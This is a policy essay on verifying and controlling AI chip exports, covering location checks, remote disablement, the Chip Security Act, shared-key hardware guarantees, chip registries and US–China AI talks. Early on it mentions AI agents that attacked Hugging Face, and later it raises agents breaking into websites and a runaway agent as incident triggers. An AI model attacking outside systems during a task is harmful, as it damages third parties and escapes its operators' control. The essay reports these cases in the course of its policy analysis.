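A chip can't respond to a delay check while it is in a crate or a warehouse, or when its owner has disconnected it from the internet. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests starting with the delay check, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong. A video tour is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and a dishonest owner could now generate the video with AI.

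The check also doesn't identify the user. A Chinese company can rent Blackwell chips in Johor without moving them, so the check wouldn't detect the trade that the November rule was meant to restrict.

For someone worried about AI accidents, the larger gap is that location checks don't show what a chip is computing. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could have been running on chips whose location everyone knew. Location checks can help keep a rival short of chips, so they contribute to safety only if the lead they protect makes AI safer.

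### Who has to hold the keys

Two kinds of key matter. The first is the chip's own signing key, whose secret half should exist only inside the chip. Anyone with the public half can check the chip's signatures. If a smuggler extracted the secret half, he could use a cheap computer in Malaysia to sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen. If Nvidia kept copies of the secret halves, it could fake replies too, and so could any thief or agency that obtained them. A verifier therefore has to trust the factory not to keep copies.

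The second is the key the manufacturer uses to sign firmware, the basic software that runs the chip. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 checks that signature when it starts up, so that it runs only firmware the company has approved. This protects owners against hackers, but it also lets whoever holds the key change what the chip does.

Whoever runs the landmark servers and keeps the results could misreport where a server is or how long a reply took. In principle, several governments could each run their own servers and compare results, because the same public keys would work for all of them.

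### From locating a chip to disabling it

CNAS separates location checks from two stronger mechanisms. One limits fast communication to a fixed group of chips, so nobody can combine thousands of them to train a frontier model. The other, called offline licensing, permits a chip to do a set amount of work, then slows it or turns it off when that amount is used up.

The most detailed off-switch design Ansari describes spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Each circuit controls an essential function and stops working unless it regularly receives a valid licence. Another design would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. Ansari judges that both need years of research, and he calls remote disablement politically speculative because many states would refuse to accept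 it.

In principle, a location check and an off-switch are quite different, and only the location check is close to ready. Brass and Aarne also describe "region locking", which combines the two by making a chip stop working if nobody can verify where it is.

A buyer who inspects a chip may be unable to tell whether it contains a location check or a remote licence, because both can use a secret key, firmware that only the manufacturer can approve, and a connection to a server abroad. The firmware determines what happens after a failed check, and the manufacturer can replace the firmware with an update. A buyer could refuse updates, but would then miss security fixes. CNAS lists forcing users to keep updating as an advantage of offline licensing.

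Manufacturers could publish their code to make it easier to check whether a chip with location checks also has a disabling function, and Ansari mentions open designs for the security processor that outsiders could audit. But buyers would still have to confirm that their chips match the published design, and few buyers can examine 80 billion transistors. A promise never to add a disabling function would help only buyers who trust it.

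### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers gave foreign buyers a reason to connect the two mechanisms. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters he was planning a bill that would track chips after their sale and stop them from starting up without a proper licence. He said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed.

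The Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, kept the tracking and left out the start-up lock. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that the draft barred any feature that could disable a chip without due process and left more intrusive ideas to a later study. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version 42 to 0 in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors charged the co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over Nvidia chips that had gone to China. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version requires neither location technology nor a remote off-switch, and it accepts some security practices that companies already follow.

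The March text gives the commerce secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The secretary chooses the type, which could be a signal check or just periodic inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a smuggler could hide the evidence before the inspector arrived. She also thinks a year is too long. Her complaint is a useful correction to fears about the Act, because Commerce could comply with the Act without adding anything to a chip.

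In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says engineers have already built working prototypes on the H100. It also complains that the industry wants proof at global scale before anyone may deploy the technology.

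By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed, approved it on 3 December. Congress had not yet published or passed the final defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

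Foster still wants the part of his plan that Congress dropped. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), on the same interview, reports that the Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not turn it off, and that Foster will propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring each advanced processor to verify its licence before it can operate.

### The backdoor inquiry

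On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia got permission to resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged risks of a "backdoor" in the chip, a hidden way for an outsider to access or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Eight days before the summons, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location checks.

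The regulator gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor, and Beijing, which was protecting Huawei, had an interest in making Chinese companies distrust the chip. But Foster had already connected tracking with shutdown, proposing both to Reuters nearly three months earlier. The American commentator Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, also described location tracking and a remote "self-destruct button" as parts of one programme, and asked whether the rest of the world could accept the risks.

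In a blog post on 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, said that the company's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. He rejected a comparison with the "find my phone" feature, saying that a phone's owner chooses whether to use it.

Four months later Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and show where the chips are. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the customer's servers reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. The program can only read, so by this description it can't turn anything off. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also prove cryptographically that the chips are genuine.

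None of this contradicted Reber as long as customers could decline the software. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software at some "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement is meant to let these companies show the Commerce Department which chips they have and where. Nvidia did not announce a starting date or explain how it would verify locations during an audit.

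The announcement weakens any reassurance that depended on customers having a choice. It doesn't show that Nvidia lied in 2025, because publicly known software isn't a hidden backdoor. Chinese officials had meanwhile resumed accusing Washington of acting on a pretext. In November, according to ynet, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the United States was using the crisis at Nvidia as an excuse for a blockade.

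### Who could misuse it?

A remote licence would let the issuing state punish a buyer for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Washington has already stopped and restarted H20 sales within three months, and Beijing regards access to chips as part of a trade truce. A government that bought chips under a remote licence would have to consider how the next tariff dispute might affect its hospitals or tax office.

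A remote off-switch would let Washington disable chips that a country already owns. Defenders can point out that Washington already has plenty of ways to hurt a country that relies on American chips, such as refusing to license the next generation. But that refusal takes effect slowly, and the chips already in the country keep working. Owning the machines has been the main protection against suddenly losing a cloud service. With an off-switch, a Kenyan ministry that owned its chips would depend on Washington almost as much as one that rented them in Virginia.

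A location check gives a foreign government much less power, but it does give the United States information, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. If Nvidia holds the results, American law enforcement could probably demand them under the CLOUD Act. CNAS argues that the check needn't disclose a chip's precise position or anything about its use. That is true of the delay measurement, which produces only a maximum distance, but less obviously so of monitoring software that also collects data on how the chips are running.

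Distrust is hardest to overcome between the American and Chinese governments, which most need to trust such a system. Ansari warns that concentrating the power to disable chips would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage". A Chinese general could plan as if Nvidia's chips contained an off-switch even without proof, because he would learn the truth only in a crisis. That suspicion alone could push China towards Huawei's chips, and the Americans would lose both the sales and the information from the location checks.

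Any added mechanism can also have security flaws. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a device from America's National Security Agency that let officials read private data and turned out to have serious weaknesses. Ansari describes repeated attacks on Intel's secure processing areas, which Intel designed to resist intruders. A state with a smuggled chip can take it apart without time pressure, and CNAS accepts that existing commercial protections weren't built for such an attacker.

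Ordinary monitoring tools leak information too. According to Tom's Hardware, an Israeli security firm, Lava, found 32 banned Nvidia chips inside China Telecom's network in October 2026 because a health-monitoring program meant for the data centre's own staff was visible from outside. Such a leak can help exporters find banned chips, but it could also let strangers list a hospital's hardware.

### Could location checks allow wider sales?

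The best argument for location checks is that they could replace cruder controls. Officials restrict whole countries partly because they can't follow a chip once it leaves the exporter. If a Polish company had been able to prove every day that its chips were in Warsaw, Washington would have had little reason to cap Poland's imports as a precaution against smuggling. CNAS (2025) proposes giving owners a way to prove that a chip is not in China. CNAS's 2024 paper goes further and proposes that the Commerce Department promise not to apply new restrictions to chips with approved security features. In October 2023, BIS asked for ideas about exempting chips whose hardware could limit the training of dangerous models.

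Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, made the commercial version of this argument to Congress in 2026. They wrote that verification would bring faster export approvals, new markets and larger contracts. They also acknowledged that they would profit from it, according to Sputnik, which relayed an NBC report.

Easier licences in exchange for location checks are so far mostly a promise. When BIS restricted chips for five countries in November 2026, it exempted buyers with American headquarters. A Malaysian company couldn't have earned that exemption by proving where its chips were. If location checks come without easier licences, buyers will have accepted more surveillance for nothing in return, and critics of the exchange will have been right.

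### Applying the six criteria

| Criterion | Location check | Licence that can disable the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Good for smuggling, poor for rentals and accidents | Could reach more dangers, but also much harmless use |
| Symmetry | Poor if only exported chips need it | Poor unless American owners need a licence too |
| Access | Depends on whether proof earns easier sales | Depends on who issues the licence |
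| Civilian use | Little burden | A hospital could lose its machines |
| Outside review | Possible if others can run servers | Difficult if one government decides |
| Price | Little to sell | Officials could trade each renewal |

The Act would improve on the AI Diffusion Rule in one respect, because the March text covers chips sent to any foreign country, so France and Portugal would face the same requirement. Leaving out chips in the United States is hard to justify even on grounds of smuggling, since a thief can ship a server from California as easily as from Malaysia. Adding American data centres would cost little if the check is only software. It would also make American officials more believable when they say the check is harmless.

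The waiver is the part of the March text least suited to the hazard the bill addresses. ZDNet Korea reports that the commerce secretary could, after consulting other departments, suspend some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness. But a smuggled chip is equally dangerous whether or not location checks hurt Nvidia's sales. Competitiveness also features in the arguments for the policy. One of the bill's sponsors presented it as a way to maintain America's technological advantage, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Huang likewise described "advancing U.S. technological leadership" as one of Nvidia's priorities when he announced the new safeguards.

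Outside review is the easiest criterion to improve on, because other states could run landmark servers and see the same replies from chips that the US government sees. Designs that also divide the authority to disable chips among several states are much less developed.

A location check gives officials little room to bargain over price, because it only tests whether a chip is close enough to the server. Foster's proposed licence would give them more leverage, because they could charge for renewing it or withhold it during a trade dispute. The US government, which would control the licence, has already taken a 25% payment for letting H200s into China.

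## Can chip controls be made politically neutral?

Under Foster's proposed start-up licence, one government would decide whether a chip in Nairobi could keep running. Several researchers have proposed arrangements in which no government could decide that alone. No rule about AI chips can be perfectly neutral, because any rule helps some countries more than others. A more modest standard is that no single state can write the rules, exempt itself from them, or cut off a country that obeys them. The proposals differ in which of these powers they would take from the United States.

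### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it for ARIA, a British research funding agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The manufacturer would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out of the chip. This "guarantee processor" could sign statements about the chip's work, for example that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without giving the exact number. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking the training of a very large model that fails a safety test. If someone forced the case open, the device would erase its secret keys.

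A flexHEG would reduce American control in two ways. Its design would be public, so Chinese or Brazilian engineers could check it for hidden functions, and changing its rules could require signatures from several states.

Publishing a design doesn't prove that it is safe. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that America's National Security Agency is suspected of secretly weakening two published encryption standards. They suggest that experts from rival countries justify each design choice to one another. If that fails, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different answers. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Other countries could trust the device as long as they didn't expect the two blocs to collude.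 But a bloc could probably also lock a rival's chips by designing its processor to sometimes give wrong answers.

David Dalrymple, who had the original idea, wanted more than this. His chip would never report to anybody, no authority would know who owned it, and its rules would limit what later rules could require. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, gave up much of this for the early versions. A chip can't distinguish someone searching software for weaknesses to repair from someone searching for weaknesses to attack, so governments would need some information from outside the chip. Inspectors would have to check the cases for tampering, which requires a list of owners. A buyer worried about Washington would most want a chip that rejects any future update containing a "kill switch", but nobody yet knows how to define the term precisely enough for a chip to do that.

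Petrie and colleagues expect demand for secure data centres, together with American export controls like the AI Diffusion Rule, to fund the first versions of this technology. Governments might then require the devices in middle-tier countries, and an international body would review the design later, perhaps after a serious accident. This is probably realistic, since somebody has to pay for the early work. But middle-tier countries would have been subject to an American design for years before anyone asked their governments to approve it.

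### How many keyholders must agree?

Suppose n states each hold a key, and chips accept a new rule only if k of them sign it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes updates of this kind. Any n − k + 1 states can block a change by refusing to sign, because fewer than k would remain.

In a hypothetical system, the seven keyholders are the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, China, Russia, India and Brazil. In this example, Japan and the Netherlands vote with the United States, Russia votes with China, and India and Brazil decide for themselves.

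| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | Can the American three block? | Can China and Russia block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | No | No |
| 5 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | Yes, and any one of them can | Yes, and either one can |

Requiring five of seven keyholders to approve a rule would favour Washington. The three in the American bloc could always stop a rule they disliked, while China and Russia would lose whenever India and Brazil sided with those three. If six had to approve, either bloc could stop a rule, and so could India and Brazil together. The choice of keyholders therefore matters as much as the threshold. If Nvidia and Microsoft held two of the keys, the American government could probably influence both.

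Requiring more keyholders to sign each update makes abuse harder, but it also makes it easier for a cheating state to block repairs. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state might secretly find a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign the update that would fix it. If all seven keyholders had to sign, one state could block the fix indefinitely. A lower threshold for security fixes would help, though the keyholders would then argue about what counts as a security fix.

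The keyholders also need to settle what happens when they can't agree. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update about every three months or stop working. If all seven keyholders had to sign each update, any one of them could stop every chip within about three months by refusing. Aarne and Petrie avoid this by requiring all the approving states to sign a new rule, but only a majority to extend an old one. With seven keyholders, a rule would lapse only if four refused, so neither bloc could end it alone. If a rule did lapse, the chips could fall back on a simple permanent one, such as a limit on cluster size, which would leave a hospital's machines running.

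### Verification in several layers

Both governments would still have to trust the devices. To spread that risk, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers of verification. Only one is inside the chip, while others use equipment outside it and the rest rely on people.

The chip itself could produce signed certificates of what it has computed. Outside the chip, a monitor could copy the traffic passing between machines, or sensors could measure physical signs of how much work the machines are doing. Inspectors could repeat part of a declared computation and compare the results. A whistleblower programme would protect and reward employees who report violations.

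An agreement built this way would not depend on accurate reports from American chips, because Chinese inspectors could bring their own monitors to data centers in Virginia and American inspectors could bring theirs to Guizhou. Several mediocre checks can also work well together. If six checks each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and they failed independently, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time.

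The layers of verification wouldn't be fully independent, since a government that controlled a data centre could interfere with its monitors and its staff at once. The layers that rely on people might also work better in the United States than in China. An American engineer who reported a violation could go to the press or a court, while a Chinese engineer would take a much greater personal risk, so the US government might complain that whistleblowers revealed more about American laboratories than about Chinese ones.

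### A chip registry and inspectors

Most schemes for verifying what chips do also need a record of where they are. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry. In Aarne and Petrie's version, an international body would register AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines, and inspectors would make random visits, which location verification could support. Gaming chips could probably be exempt, and a census could find most existing AI chips fairly easily because a few large companies own them.

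American officials and Nvidia now know more than anyone else about who has bought which chips. The registry would end Washington's advantage by letting other countries, such as Indonesia, see the same entries. But Washington would keep its licensing powers unless it gave them up separately, so the registry alone wouldn't change who may buy chips.

Factories would need the closest supervision. Aarne and Petrie want a representative of each major bloc on site, independent tests of every guarantee processor, and inspections of a random sample of about one finished device in 1,000. If p is the share sampled and n the number of sabotaged devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 63% for 1,000 sabotaged devices, but only about 10% for 100 and 0.1% for one, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the sabotage. Sampling therefore protects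 well against someone who needs thousands of altered chips to train a forbidden model, but poorly against a thief, who may need only one compromised device to steal a finished model.

A neutral inspectorate would also depend on tips from national intelligence agencies, as nuclear inspectors have. A few states have far better satellites and spies than others, and they could choose which violations to report. As a result, the inspectorate could end up mostly investigating violations that the United States suspects.

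### Guaranteed access and the nuclear fuel bank

Registries and keys do little to help a country that can't get chips. The closest precedent for guaranteeing supply is the bank of low-enriched uranium that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns in Kazakhstan. Warren Buffett pledged $50 million towards it in 2006, governments contributed about twice as much, and the first fuel arrived in 2019. The bank holds 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor.

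A country can buy from the IAEA's uranium fuel bank if political events have cut off its normal supply and it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. It has to pay, but it doesn't have to support anyone's foreign policy or give up enriching uranium itself. Many developing countries had feared that the bank would be used to pressure them into giving up enrichment. By the criteria used earlier for safety controls, the bank does very well on access and price. It takes away supplier states' power to stop a compliant country's reactor by refusing to sell it fuel.

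A compute bank would be harder to run than the fuel bank because AI chips fall behind within a few years, while uranium keeps for decades. A stock of 50,000 H100s, the Diffusion Rule's cap for a single country, would cost about $1.2 billion at the price implied by Anthropic's figures, roughly eight times what the fuel bank cost to set up. The bank would do better to hold a right to a share of each year's chip production, or to computing time in several countries. TSMC would have to honour the right to chips during a shortage, when its largest customers would pay more for them.

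FlexHEGs could provide another kind of guarantee. Petrie and colleagues describe a leading state placing a copy of its model on devices in another country. The recipient could use it privately, the supplier couldn't take it back, and nobody could copy it or remove its safeguards. This would address the complaint about dependence better than cloud access does, because a tariff dispute couldn't end the recipient's access. The recipient would still have to accept the safeguards the supplier considered necessary.

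### China's proposals

China's alternative covers development in much more detail than control over chips. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI an "international public good" and says it brings unprecedented risks. PPC Land's *China unveils global AI governance action plan framework* counts 13 points in the plan, including safety, infrastructure and data standards. The plan's principles include fairness, safety and respect for sovereignty, in the translation of China Government Network's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

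Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the same Shanghai conference in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that it will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), ten African countries. Xi Jinping described it as a response to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the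 conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

WAICO could take some agenda-setting away from Washington, which Cai Cuihong would welcome, and it gives countries like Indonesia a seat they didn't have when BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule. Its influence over chips is less clear. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne lists the United States, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea among the founders, so the organisation can't direct most of the supply chain. China could offer members access to its own compute. The day after the signing, Chinese government departments published a plan that covers eight areas, including better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). But Chinese factories can't yet meet China's own demand for advanced chips.

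Xinhua summarises the organisation's aims as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" and promoting cooperation. Inspectors, shared keys and penalties don't appear in that summary, and a strong principle of sovereignty would make all three difficult. Because the organisation is based in Shanghai and its Chinese founder is much richer than most other members, it would also have to show that it was independent of its host. Beijing's critics could judge it by the tests Beijing applies to American policy, starting with whether China would accept a ruling against itself.

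### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the talks by November. Guo Jiakun, who had denounced the Diffusion Rule and Amodei's essay, called the dialogue an "important pathway" but repeated that the United Nations should have the central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

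Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

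Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on renting chips abroad. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on safety management, but other accounts are narrower. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the leaders agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the wider meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders there that he opposed global regulation that might constrain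 AI.

None of this takes any control over chips away from the United States. Bessent said after the summit that Washington would keep restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump suggested on Fox News that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). This is again a sliding scale, and the US government alone sets it. McGuire told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

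The dialogue between Washington and Beijing is still useful for safety, because the two governments can warn each other about a runaway AI agent without settling who may own which chips. It is much less useful to countries outside it. A chip agreement might satisfy both governments and leave a country like Brazil having to follow rules set by both.

### Who makes the chips?

Even a neutral rule built into chips depends on the factories that make them. For the next few years the most important of these will be TSMC's in Taiwan, and most of the companies that design the chips will be American. The keyholders could refuse to approve a sabotaged design, but they couldn't make TSMC produce more chips or send them to Indonesia. The US government could fully accept shared keys and still decide who received the chips.

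Aarne and Petrie's supervision plan would place Chinese representatives in Taiwanese factories. Taipei would object on security grounds, and Beijing, which claims Taiwan, would probably object to a Taiwanese government delegation inspecting factories in Shanghai. The two sides might use staff from an international body instead, but they would still have to agree on which body.

China could make its own devices, and the requirement would then apply to Huawei's chips too. The requirement would burden China more, because each chip lost to destructive testing or a faulty case would come out of a smaller supply.

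### Who can leave?

Petrie and colleagues admit that any state able to make chips could leave the arrangement by resuming production of chips without the device. The rules would still be enforced on the chips it already had, which would slow its departure and give the other states some time to react.

A country that can't make chips, such as Kenya, would have to obey rules it disliked or stop buying the chips. The United States and its partners could leave most easily, China could leave with worse chips, and everyone else would be bound. The arrangement would therefore be most binding on the states with the least power to abuse it. Aarne and Petrie mention one remedy, spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make advanced chips alone. No country has a complete chain today, but the United States and its partners together have almost all of one.

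Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relied only on verification might be more stable because it would be easier to leave. If one side stopped complying and the other noticed quickly, the other could stop too, so the first would gain little. If the chips enforced the rules, a state that had secretly learned to disable the enforcement might be free of the limits while its rival was still trying to unlock its own chips.

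Aarne and Petrie also ask when a state would prefer to stay in an agreement. In a simpler version of their model, the present balance of power is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. A state that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If c is the chance of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.75 × (1 − c). This is less than 1 when c is above about 11%, so the state does better by staying. Their own threshold is about 10%.

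The result depends on how confident each side is. An American official who put the chance of winning at 90% would stay only if the chance of catastrophe were above 26%. The leading state has the most reason to leave and is also the one able to do so.

### Do equal rules freeze an unequal position?

That model assumes that an agreement preserves the present balance and that both sides value it equally, but China may value it less. If Beijing valued its position under the agreement at 0.8 instead of 1, staying in the agreement would be its better choice only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 29%, rather than 11%.

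If the United States and China both stopped adding chips, or both gave up half of them, the United States would keep the 16-to-one advantage that 80,000 Hours estimates. Under a common ceiling of four times China's present compute, the United States would have to give up three-quarters of its compute, and China could quadruple its own. But China could reach the ceiling only if its own factories improved or Washington sold it chips, so an equal ceiling combined with export controls would remain unequal in practice.

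Limits on single training runs have a similar flaw. Both countries might promise not to train a model with more than a set number of operations. The limit would bind American laboratories first because they are closer to it, but the United States could then use its larger stock of chips to run more copies of the permitted models or to look for better algorithms. Aarne and Petrie recognise that limits on inputs would leave this advantage in place.

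They distinguish two promises a leading state might make. It could promise to keep the balance of power roughly level, by sharing its models or giving others a veto over large training runs. Or it could keep advancing but promise not to threaten other states' survival, for example by not developing weapons that would make their nuclear deterrents useless. They expect leading states to prefer the promise about survival and lagging states the one about balance. A lagging state has reason to insist on balance early, because once the gap has grown, the leader may have military technologies that nobody thought to name in the agreement.

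Mutual vetoes are the most direct way to give the weaker side some power. In the simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the other's AI compute by refusing to renew its licences. Beijing could then slow an American company as easily as Washington could slow a Chinese one, so both would have a reason to bargain before using the power. This is fairer than Foster's licence, but countries outside the two blocs would be exposed to both unless they held keys of their own. Congress would also have to let a Chinese official help decide whether data centres in Texas keep running, which seems very unlikely at present. Beijing would find it just as hard to give an American official the same power over Chinese data centres.

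Sharing models would require less of both sides. A country that could keep the model it received would no longer lose everything in a dispute with the supplier. But the model would fall behind within a year or two, so the country would also need a guarantee covering the next one. The supplier could refuse that guarantee whenever it decided its lead mattered more.
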